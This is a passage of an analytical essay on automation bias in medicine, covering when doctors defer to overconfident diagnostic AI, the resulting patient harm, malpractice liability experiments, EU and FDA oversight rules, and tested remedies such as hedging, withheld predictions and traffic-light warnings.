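She can also order a CT scan. If she and the AI agreed on a heart attack, the scan might not be worth the delay. Their disagreement makes the scan more valuable, because the result is more likely to change what she does. In many real cases, the best response to a confident contradiction is to get the one piece of evidence that would settle the matter, rather than to defer or hold firm.

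### Philosophers on disagreement

Philosophers have mostly asked who should prevail when a doctor and an AI disagree. Pozzi and colleagues review three answers.

Grote and Berens (2020) consider a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify a skin lesion differently and with similar confidence. The dermatologist can't easily tell how much weight to give the algorithm without knowing how it works. But its developers probably trained and validated it on the opinions of several experts, so "deferring would seem like a reasonable choice". Bjerring and Busch (2021) go further and argue that a doctor who cares about the truth must align her verdict with that of a superior AI, although this conflicts with patient-centred medicine. Her practical know-how might excuse her for departing from its advice, but the burden of proof is on her.

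Pozzi and colleagues reply that claims of AI superiority are often exaggerated, and that a doctor's trained gut feeling is more than an excuse. The 2026 results weaken the first point, but less than the headline scores suggest.

The EU's AI Act and the World Health Organization's guidance call for people to be able to override an AI. Pozzi and colleagues object that such rules don't specify when a doctor should do so. They point out that overriding a good system can itself cause harm, as in the 2015 rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers in England, where a person overruled a computerised safety system and five people suffered serious injuries.

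Kempt and Nagel (2022) propose that a second physician should give an opinion whenever an AI contradicts the first, since two physicians can exchange reasons and share responsibility. But there may not be time for this in an emergency, and the second physician may suggest yet another treatment. The rule also doesn't help when the doctor and the AI agree on a wrong answer. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* considers letting the patient decide, but concludes that patients can't reasonably choose between the doctor and the AI because they aren't equipped to assess either.

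Pozzi and colleagues would rather drop the question of who has authority. Under the definition they use, an authority gives people a reason to set aside their other evidence. They think doctors should instead treat an AI's output as one more piece of evidence. Dr. Parker might then reconsider, repeat a test, or settle on a short course of blood thinners that neither she nor the AI had first proposed. The ICU physicians who improved on weak advice by adjusting it did something similar.

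This is sound advice for treatments that can be adjusted by degree, but it helps the emergency doctor less. Treating the AI's output as evidence also leaves open how much weight to give it. If the AI is accurate and well calibrated enough, a doctor who weighs its output properly will agree with it nearly every time, which in practice is hard to distinguish from deference.

### Why treatment may be different

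Physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at diagnosis but argue that people must still make treatment decisions. Rodman is well placed to judge this because he is a senior author of the Boston emergency study. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises their commentary, published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* that October.

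They argue that a treatment plan, unlike a diagnosis, has no single correct answer. Someone has to choose which risks a particular patient should accept, and guidelines are based on trials whose participants may have had fewer illnesses or different goals than that patient. Departing from the textbook answer is often good medicine, and someone must be accountable for it. They think a clinician who will be held accountable weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose", but that her responsibility is real only if she still reasons about the decision herself.

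*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) cites earlier work in which clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective than a conversational AI's. An LLM can list every textbook test without having to decide, as a doctor must, which ones are worth the patient's time and money. But in the paper's own small study, nine primary care physicians working alone followed only 50.5% of guideline recommendations, mostly because they left things out. They improved by adding some of the AI's suggestions and filtering out others, and few of the changes did harm.

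AI also does well on tests of treatment decisions. In the published version of the Boston research, o1 scored 89% on written management cases, while physicians scored 34%. Parsons and Rodman could fairly reply that such a test needs an answer key, and they think decisions about real patients don't have one. But having a stake in the outcome may not always improve a decision, since a doctor who fears blame may order needless tests or choose the option that is easiest to defend.

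Their argument is also consistent with a doctor accepting the AI's diagnosis. Dr. Parker could accept everything the software reports about the clot and still decide, with her patient, that the risk of bleeding matters more. Diagnosis and treatment are much harder to separate for the emergency doctor, whose diagnosis almost determines the treatment.

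## Patient harm and legal responsibility

When a doctor follows an AI's wrong diagnosis, her patient is treated for the wrong disease, even if she had good reason to follow it. The MIT group's fifth premise, that such errors reach real patients, is plausible but has less direct evidence than the premises about doctors' behaviour. Hospitals and lawmakers rely on doctors to stop the AI's mistakes, but malpractice law may give doctors a reason to accept them.

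### From a wrong suggestion to an injury

Several things must go wrong for the emergency doctor's patient to be harmed. The AI shows "heart attack" when the aorta is torn. The doctor would have diagnosed the tear on her own, but she accepts the AI's answer instead. She cancels the CT scan, and no colleague questions the diagnosis. She then gives anti-clotting drugs, and the patient bleeds from the tear, or the surgery he needs comes hours too late.

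The percentages in this table are illustrative, not measured. They show how quickly the number of cases falls along such a chain in a hospital network with 100,000 cases a year.

| Step | Share | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is wrong | 5% | 5,000 |
| The doctor would have been right without it | 60% | 3,000 |
| She switches to the AI's answer | 20% | 600 |
| Nobody catches the error later | 50% | 300 |

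The two harmful switch rates measured in dermatology, about 14% and 35%, would give 210 and 525 uncaught errors instead of 300. The 50% catch rate is harder to estimate because experiments on deference nearly always end with the doctor's decision. It may be too high if colleagues who read the wrong diagnosis in the notes start to believe it too. But not every uncaught error injures someone, because some patients recover anyway and some wrong diagnoses still lead to the right treatment.

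The calculation should also include the errors that the AI prevents. Suppose that doctors alone would have misdiagnosed 10% of the 95,000 cases the AI gets right, and that they accept its correction in 20% of those, fixing 1,900 mistakes. If colleagues would have caught half of these anyway, the AI prevents 950 uncaught errors and causes 300. With the other assumptions unchanged, it prevents more uncaught errors than it causes as long as doctors alone would get more than about 3% of the 95,000 cases wrong.

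That comparison treats all errors as equally serious, which they aren't. It also leaves out a legal difference between the two groups. Some of the 300 patients may discover that their doctor abandoned a correct diagnosis, and they may sue, while the 950 will probably never know that the software helped them.

### The same mistake in many hospitals

Suppose 50 networks of this size buy the same system. Between them they would have 15,000 uncaught errors of this kind a year.

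The software's errors are systematic, which also makes some of them harder to notice. If it misses torn aortas in patients with an unusual set of symptoms, and 50 networks each see two such patients a year, then 100 patients a year are at risk, but no network has enough cases to spot a pattern. A patient who seeks a second opinion elsewhere may get the same wrong answer from the same software, and the new doctor may mistake it for independent confirmation.

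Once someone finds a mistake in shared software, the developer can correct it everywhere at once, whereas retraining thousands of doctors takes years. How far this offsets the harm of repeating the same mistake across many hospitals depends on whether those hospitals pool their error reports.

### Skill loss

Doctors catch an AI's mistakes with skills they may practise less once they have the AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after.

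A fall of six percentage points is large, and the doctors were experienced. But the researchers compared two periods without randomising anyone, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. They also measured how well doctors found growths unaided, which isn't quite the same as noticing that an AI is wrong.

Skill loss could be easy to miss in a study of deference, and a hospital that tracked only harmful switches would mistake it for improvement. In the earlier example, the AI gets 5,000 cases wrong, and doctors on their own would be right about 60% of them. If that share fell to 50% after some years and the switch rate stayed at 20%, harmful switches would fall from 600 to 500, because doctors would have fewer correct diagnoses to give up. But the number of these cases that doctors get wrong would rise from 2,600 to 3,000.

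### Documented harm and inferred harm

Programs that read ECGs provide the clearest documented example of wrong output affecting real patients. In the study of mistaken atrial fibrillation readings mentioned earlier, some patients faced the risks of treatment for a condition they didn't have. Those cases don't show how many of the clinicians would have read the ECG correctly without the computer.

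Court cases so far provide little evidence about whether diagnostic AI steers doctors toward wrong decisions. In *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, Bettelheim (2026) mentions a wrongful-death suit in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. The suit is evidence that algorithms have featured in disputes over a patient's death, but it doesn't establish that the software led a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis.

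A shortage of documented cases is weak evidence that patients are safe, because few such injuries would be clearly documented even if they were common. An incident report would have to include the AI's output, the doctor's judgement before she saw it, and the harm that followed. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* points out that most malpractice cases settle out of court and out of the public record, or take years. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees only software that meets the legal definition of a medical device, which excludes some of the AI that doctors use.

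A more recent trial, from 2026, tested certified software but also did not measure injuries. According to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026), the ALLIANCE trial had 82 physicians from seven hospitals in two countries diagnose complex rheumatology cases. Some could use conventional search tools, and the others Prof. Valmed, a certified diagnostic support system built on an LLM.

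| | Search tools | Prof. Valmed |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct before using the tool | 23.3% | 22.2% |
| First diagnosis correct afterwards | 35.0% | 33.3% |
| Time per case | 206 seconds | 94 seconds |

The software cut the time per case by more than half but improved accuracy no more than a search did. Physicians still rated the quality of its support higher, and the researchers flagged persistent overconfidence and over-reliance on the AI.

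In the trial, the two groups were wrong about equally often and didn't differ significantly in confidence, which doesn't quite support Yesil Science's warning that such tools could lead to rapid, highly confident errors. A doctor could also spend the two minutes she saves on examining the patient. But equal averages can hide cases where doctors changed a right decision to a wrong one, if a similar number changed a wrong decision to a right one. The trial does show that certifying a tool doesn't guarantee that it will make doctors more accurate.

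The claim that overconfident AI injures patients by overturning correct diagnoses is inferred from experiments on written cases and simulated patients, together with the fact that wrong treatment can hurt people. I find the inference hard to dispute, but we can't use it to estimate how many patients are harmed.

### How jurors judge a doctor who overrules the AI

The main study behind Bettelheim's November 2026 report on the legal risk of disagreeing with AI appeared in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to judge two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed, and in the other, a radiologist missed signs of lung cancer and the patient died.

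The table shows the results for the brain bleed.

| What participants learned about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing; the case involved no AI | 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It also missed the bleed, and how often its all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
| It found the bleed | 73% |

Participants judged the radiologist much more harshly when the AI had been right, even though the radiologist made the same mistake every time. In the lung cancer case, 79% sided with the patient when the AI had spotted the cancer. Fewer did so when they learned the AI's error rate, presumably because they realised that a radiologist has to dismiss some false alarms.

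These figures imply a reward for deference, which we can put a rough number on. Let p be the probability that the AI is right when it contradicts the doctor. Assume that one of them is right, that either mistake is equally likely to end in a lawsuit, and that jurors would treat any mistake as they treated this one. Overruling the AI carries the smaller legal risk only if

$$p \times 0.73 < (1 - p) \times 0.50$$

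which means that p must be below about 41%. A doctor who cared only about lawsuits would therefore follow the AI unless she was at least 59% sure that it was wrong. For a doctor who is firmly convinced of her diagnosis, that makes no difference. It could tip the decision for one who holds the right diagnosis tentatively, and she is the one whom a confident display is most likely to sway.

These experiments did not test the emergency doctor's situation. If she had written "torn aorta" in the notes and then treated a heart attack because of the AI's output, the patient's lawyer could show the jury that she had been right at first. Jurors might forgive that less readily than a case in which she and the AI were both wrong. The participants also decided alone after reading a short summary, without hearing expert witnesses or arguing with other jurors.

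A radiologist can reduce the penalty by reading the scan before seeing the AI's result. In a second study, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, the same group gave 282 people another version of the brain bleed case. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, describes a case in which the AI flagged the scan, the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient was injured after receiving t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that makes a bleed worse. According to AJMC (2026), 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's flag already visible, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when she had read it both before and after seeing the flag.

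The radiologist's conclusion was equally wrong in both versions, so participants seem to have given her credit for making up her own mind first. But a second reading takes time, and many radiologists will find it easier to agree with the AI or order another scan. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too ...". Patients bear the anxiety and expense of any extra tests.

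#### Treatment advice in the United States and Germany

The same tendency appears when the AI recommends a treatment. The experiment in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) used a hypothetical case in which a cancer patient is harmed after a doctor accepts or rejects an AI's advice on her chemotherapy dose. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults and extended it to 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. It included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas American courts use lay juries.

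Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| The doctor gave | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| The standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| The standard dose, against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| A non-standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| A non-standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

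(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip.)

In all six comparisons between doctors who gave the same dose, participants rated the doctor as more reasonable when the AI had recommended that dose. The difference was statistically significant in four of the comparisons. Among US adults, it was a modest 0.42 points for either dose, and even the doctor who departed from both the AI's advice and standard practice scored above the middle of the scale.

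Tacconelli and colleagues present this as good news, since legal scholars had feared that malpractice law would stop doctors from using AI. The same result is less welcome to anyone worried about doctors deferring to AI, because it gives some legal protection to a doctor who follows a wrong suggestion, at least when her hospital routinely uses the tool, as in this case.

#### What doctors fear

Doctors worry about liability both when they follow an AI's advice and when they reject it. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), all ten physicians interviewed were concerned that colleagues might rely on an AI without thinking critically, which could count as negligence. Some also worried about documentation, and one wondered how recording that they had accepted or rejected the AI's advice might affect their liability. That worry is realistic for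 radiologists because some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently with the images, as *Radiologist burnout* notes. If a radiologist wrongly overrules the AI, the patient's lawyer could use those findings as evidence.

Greater liability does not necessarily make physicians defer more to AI. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) concludes from a mathematical model that physicians may use AI too little when liability is moderate, for fear of blame. When liability is high, they may use it too much, because the developer then has a stronger incentive to make the AI accurate. Although the result is theoretical, it is a useful warning against assuming that the law affects every doctor the same way.

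### Who pays when the AI is wrong

For now, legal responsibility usually falls on the doctor or her employer. Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner (*The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, 2026) that health care providers remain liable in most US states when something goes wrong while they are using AI. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that the public also consistently held physicians more responsible than the AI's vendor, the hospital system that adopted it, or regulators.

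In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants hospitals, insurers and vendors that require the use of an AI product to be held responsible for its harmful errors, and AI companies to disclose their products' limitations and performance.

The case for shielding doctors from liability is strong when they can't check the AI's inputs. Bettelheim gives the example of a plausible treatment recommendation that rests on incomplete laboratory results. But a badly drafted shield could make doctors defer to the AI more. If a doctor were immune whenever she followed the software and liable whenever she overruled it, her safest course would be to follow it every time. A law could avoid this by protecting any decision she made with reasonable care, whether or not it matched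 the AI's.

### The EU's oversight duty

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override it, and stay aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias.

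Much diagnostic AI falls under this rule. According to the International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices*, AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if an outside body must assess it.

The duty doesn't apply to these products yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards aren't ready. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the rules now take effect on 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a year later than planned.

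The amendments don't change the wording of Article 14, but they could narrow its reach. The European Commission may limit how far Articles 9 to 15 apply where medical device law already gives equal or better protection, provided that overall protection doesn't fall. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify the details. *AI Act deal lands* (2026), by the device industry group MedTech Europe, complains that medical devices did not get an exemption like the one industrial AI won.

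Hospitals already have a weaker duty to support "AI literacy" among staff who use these systems, though the amended text doesn't require them to guarantee any particular level. Neither duty ensures that a doctor will resist a wrong suggestion. Article 14 requires that doctors be able to stay aware of the risk of over-reliance and to override the system, and the physicians in the Pakistan trial were able to do both.

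### US rules on software a doctor can check

American law makes the doctor's ability to check the software a condition for escaping regulation. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support software isn't a medical device if it meets four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets:

1. It doesn't process medical images, or signals and patterns such as an ECG.
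2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It lets her review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

The current guidance dates from 29 January 2026 and isn't legally binding. For software to meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how it works, what data they used, and how well it performed in validation studies. The FDA also recommends that the software flag missing or unexpected patient data.

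The guidance defines automation bias much as psychologists do. Under the guidance, software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, because the bias grows when a doctor has no time to consider other information. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from her weight, blood pressure and similar data may escape regulation, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours is still a device. The emergency department's chest pain system would be a device for that reason alone, and also because it analyses ECGs. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't defined "time critical", so less obvious cases remain uncertain.

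The fourth criterion is based on the assumption that doctors will rely less on a recommendation if they can check the reasoning behind it. Experiments on explanations give this little support, since written reasons made medical students more likely to accept a wrong drug. Doctors may also never check the reasoning, even when they can.

The FDA also allows software that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values to present only one when the alternatives are "highly improbable", as long as a professional reviews it. This makes overconfidence a regulatory problem, because if the software itself judges how improbable the alternatives are, an overconfident program will omit the correct diagnosis in some of the cases where the doctor most needs to see it.

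## Ways to reduce deference to wrong advice

A doctor who is free to override an AI still has to know when to do so. Researchers have tried to help by changing what the AI displays, either hiding its doubtful answers or putting a warning beside them, and by changing how the doctor works. Turning the software off would stop its advice from leading doctors to switch from a right answer to a wrong one, but a good remedy also has to preserve the switches from wrong to right.

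The earlier example of 1,000 cases shows why both halves of that test matter. The doctor made 28 harmful switches and 102 beneficial ones, a net gain of 74 correct diagnoses. A remedy that made her half as likely to accept any suggestion would leave 14 harmful switches and 51 beneficial ones. She would look much less biased, but she would make 37 fewer correct diagnoses. Halving the harmful switches would increase her correct diagnoses only if she lost fewer than 14 beneficial ones.

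In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, 125 participants judged whether patients had bleeding inside the skull. Rejecting correct AI advice hurt their performance more than following wrong advice did. Few researchers measure both kinds of error, though. Jackson and colleagues found that only seven of the 45 studies they reviewed measured how clinicians changed their decisions after seeing the advice, so most remedies have been only partly tested.

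### Making the AI express doubt

The MIT group's remedy is BODHI, which stands for Balanced, Open-minded, Diagnostic, Humble and Inquisitive. Developers apply it by adding instructions to an existing LLM, without retraining the model.

According to MIT News, the design starts with a self-check using the Epistemic Virtue Score, a measure Janan Arslan and Kurt Benke of the University of Melbourne developed to keep the model's confidence in line with the uncertainty and complexity of the case. If the model's confidence exceeds what the evidence supports, the system can flag the mismatch, ask for a particular test or piece of history, or recommend a specialist.

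A grid called the Virtue Activation Matrix then sets how the model should respond. The project's website, *BODHI Framework*, describes four responses, which depend on the model's confidence and the complexity of the case:

| | Simple case | Complex case |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | Proceed and monitor | Stay watchful and offer alternatives |
| Low confidence | Ask for clarification and review | Escalate to a human expert |

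The model answers in two passes. The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers look to create a more 'humble' AI* describes the first as an internal analysis. The model classifies the task, estimates its uncertainty, lists missing information, writes one or two clarifying questions and notes any danger signs. In the second pass, it writes the reply the doctor sees, following the response the matrix selected.

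This could work well for the emergency doctor. The first pass might find that her notes don't include whether the pain was tearing or whether blood pressure differed between the patient's arms, both of which can be signs of a torn aorta. The AI would then ask about them in its reply.

But the matrix depends on the model's own estimate of its confidence, which is often too high. A model that assigns 92% confidence to a heart attack diagnosis and classifies the chest pain as routine would fall under "proceed and monitor". The version that Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues published in January uses the stakes of the case instead of the model's confidence, so the system involves a human when a situation is life-threatening, even if the case looks simple. This seems a better safeguard against overconfidence, although in an emergency department it would apply to a large share of patients.

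A sample reply on the project's software page, *BODHI*, also shows that a reply can ask questions and still be risky. It asks a user with chest pain about shortness of breath, but it also recommends 325 mg of aspirin for anyone who isn't allergic. That is common advice for a suspected heart attack, but aspirin hinders clotting and could worsen bleeding from a torn aorta.

#### What the test measured

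Arslan and colleagues tested BODHI on 200 written cases from HealthBench Hard, a collection of difficult health questions. They ran two small models, already old by 2026 standards, five times each.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with appropriate clarifying questions | 0.0% → 73.5% | 7.8% → 97.3% |
| Overall quality score | 0.0% → 2.2% | 2.5% → 19.1% |
| Communication quality | Down about 12 points | Down about 12 points |

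The rise in clarifying questions is limited evidence of improvement, because the first pass instructs the model to write them. The overall score is stronger evidence, at least for GPT-4.1-mini. According to The Brighter Side of News, the researchers regard the fall in communication quality as an acceptable trade-off, since a hedged reply full of questions reads less smoothly than a confident one.

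The paper also reports very large effect sizes, such as a Cohen's d of 11.56 for GPT-4.1-mini's overall score. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. A 16.6-point gain with a d of 11.56 implies a standard deviation of only 1.4 points, which is far too small for scores on 200 different cases. It probably measures how much the average score varied between the five runs. If so, the effect size is evidence that the gain is repeatable, not that it is very large for a typical case.

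No clinicians took part in the experiment, so it can't show whether BODHI prevents harmful switches or preserves beneficial ones. Maximin Lange, one of BODHI's developers, acknowledged in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) that the framework still needs testing in real clinical work.

#### Hedging that doctors learn to ignore

A model that asks questions in 97% of cases may be right to do so when all the cases are hard. But if it asks as often in easy cases, the questions won't help a doctor tell which diagnoses to distrust. She may soon stop reading them, like the nurse who dismissed the sepsis alerts after weeks of false alarms. HealthBench Hard can't show whether a model using BODHI would give a plain answer when one is appropriate.

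Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues anticipate part of this objection: they want humility that supports collaboration, not "self-abasing hesitation" that makes a system less useful. Starke, Drogt and Jongsma argue in *Computer Says* that when the evidence is very strong, overly cautious output can mislead as much as overconfident output. A doctor who sees "possible heart attack, please consider other causes" beside an ECG that unmistakably shows a heart attack may delay urgent treatment.

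Hedging can also make a model less accurate. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) added a short request for humility to AI agents' instructions. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, GPT-5 then escalated problems 28 percentage points more often, but its accuracy fell by six points. Rewording the prompt does not always work, either. In *CLEAR* (2026), a study of medical question answering, different instructions left the models' overall behaviour much the same. BODHI's two passes change more than the wording, which may be why they had a larger effect.

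Some evidence suggests that people respond usefully to hedged language. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a systematic review, describes an experiment by Pak and colleagues in which polite or hedged chatbot replies made users modestly better at detecting false content. In another, by Hwang and colleagues, warning people that the AI might invent facts made them less likely to accept its misinformation, especially if they enjoyed effortful thinking. The first result is more encouraging if users became better at telling true from false, and not just more suspicious of everything, since general suspicion would lead them to reject good advice too.

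### Withholding doubtful answers

Selective prediction goes further than hedging. The AI gives no answer at all when its confidence is below a set threshold. If C is its confidence, t is the threshold and Z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, two numbers describe the result:

$$\text{coverage} = \Pr(C \geq t) \qquad \text{error rate} = \Pr(Z = 0 \mid C \geq t)$$

Coverage is the share of cases where the doctor sees an answer, and the error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the confidence threshold for showing an answer lowers coverage and should also lower the error rate, if the AI is less confident when it is wrong.

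The overconfident model from the earlier calibration example gave 400 diagnoses at 95% confidence, of which 80 were wrong, and 600 at 70%, of which 180 were wrong. If the system showed only diagnoses with at least 80% confidence, the doctor would see just the first 400. This would hide 180 of the model's 260 mistakes, but also 420 of its 740 correct diagnoses. The error rate among the displayed diagnoses would fall only from 26% to 20%, and all 80 remaining mistakes would have 95% confidence. A threshold is therefore least effective against confident errors, which worry the MIT group most.

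#### When clinicians see no answer

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) tested how clinicians respond when an AI withholds an answer. In the study, 259 clinicians in nine US states chose treatments for hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these, or none.

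Every clinician judged three cases without AI and then six with it. In three of those six, at least one of the AI's predictions was potentially harmful, and nearly all such predictions were wrong. A random half of the clinicians saw all the predictions. The others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the potentially harmful ones. The table covers only the conditions for which the AI's prediction was potentially harmful.

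| | Correct treatment decisions | Unnecessary treatment | Missed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Unnecessary treatment is the share of absent conditions that clinicians treated, and missed treatment is the share of present conditions that they did not treat. Withholding the predictions removed almost all the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. Jabbour and colleagues point out that missed treatment may be more harmful in these patients because delaying antibiotics can be dangerous.

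The seven-point difference in accuracy between no AI and withheld predictions could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatment was statistically significant. The order of the cases could still explain some of that rise, because the clinicians always did the three cases without AI first and may have been more tired or hurried by the time they reached the others.

#### Why silence can reassure

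Clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. Before they could continue, they had to tick a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but they may not have remembered this while judging a patient.

Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the displayed predictions drew attention away from the missing one. For example, the emergency doctor's screen might show "heart attack: likely", "blood clot in the lungs: unlikely" and "torn aorta: the model defers to you". Unlike the first line, the last gives her nothing to act on, so the torn aorta is easier to forget.

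Hiding all of the AI's output on a doubtful case may be safer, because output that physicians don't see can't draw their attention to the wrong disease. In an experiment cited by Jabbour and colleagues, Bondi and colleagues (2022) found that withholding the output reduced the harm from wrong advice. The participants were doing a wildlife conservation task and saw either all of the output or none of it.

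The 78 clinicians who had used decision support software before seemed less affected when the AI withheld its prediction. Their rate of missed treatments rose by two percentage points, compared with 13 among the 181 who hadn't used such software. The comparison was exploratory, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so their experience with the software may not explain the difference.

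A real system would probably do worse than the one in the study, which used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. It hid every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the predictions it hid were correct. A hospital doesn't have the true diagnoses in advance, so it would have to use a confidence threshold, which would let confident mistakes through and hide more good advice. The results also exclude most of the AI's correct predictions, so they don't show how many beneficial switches a real system would lose.

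### Adding a warning

Software can display a doubtful answer with a warning instead of hiding it. The doctor can then still use the answer if she has other reasons to believe it.

In June 2026, the group that ran the trial of planted ChatGPT errors in Pakistan posted *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which tested two warnings meant to reduce deference to wrong advice. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 72 physicians trained in AI six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which they could consult or ignore. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. A random half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw the warnings, which were ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation.

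According to the trial's registration, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average rating determined the color of the traffic light. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange otherwise.

The physicians who received the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with planted errors, the difference on those cases was about 15 points. This is the most promising result so far for a remedy tested on physicians using an LLM, and the software would be cheap to run.

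The trial still doesn't settle whether the warnings improve decisions when the advice is wrong without worsening them when it is right. The main result averages over good and bad advice, so a large gain on the flawed recommendations could hide a small loss on the sound ones. The registration doesn't mention recording physicians' diagnoses before they see the advice. Since physicians saw both warnings or neither, the result doesn't show which warning helped.

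The test of the traffic light was probably also easier than hospital use would be, because people had planted the errors. The three LLMs that rated the advice may be good at spotting a planted contradiction but much worse at spotting a mistake that LLMs naturally make, particularly as one of them was the same model that had supplied the advice. Lange warns that using AI to check AI can end in "cross-checking hallucinations".

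Red lights also mean less when the AI is seldom wrong. Suppose the raters give a red light to 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. These are invented figures, but they show what happens to 1,000 answers:

| | Half the answers are wrong, as in the trial | A tenth of the answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with a red light | 400 | 80 |
| Right answers with a red light | 100 | 180 |
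| Share of red lights on wrong answers | 80% | 31% |

In the second column, more than two-thirds of the red lights are false alarms, so a doctor who rejected every red answer would lose 180 correct suggestions to avoid 80 wrong ones. A red light would still be a good reason to look again, but she might stop checking after enough false alarms.

#### Overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases

A different kind of warning tells people how well the AI has performed before. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared several versions of this warning with 272 US adults on a non-medical task. Participants used details such as age, education and job to judge whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right about 32 of the 40.

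| Participants saw | Average share correct |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| The prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. An overall accuracy of 80% applies equally to every prediction, so people can't use it to tell which eight predictions are wrong. If the same is true for physicians, the traffic light probably helped more in Qazi's trial than ChatGPT's test results.

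The researchers trained a second model to predict where the AI would make mistakes. It sorted people into groups with similar characteristics, and the screen showed how often the AI had been right about each person's group. A hospital could similarly display "right in 62% of past patients over 75 with this ECG pattern" instead of "right in 90% of patients".

Four of the AI's eight mistakes came with a suitably low figure for confidence or past accuracy, and the other four came with a misleadingly high one. People who saw either confidence or past accuracy were less likely than those who saw only the prediction to follow the mistakes with low figures, but more likely to follow those with high figures. Whether showing these figures helps overall depends on how well calibrated the system is.

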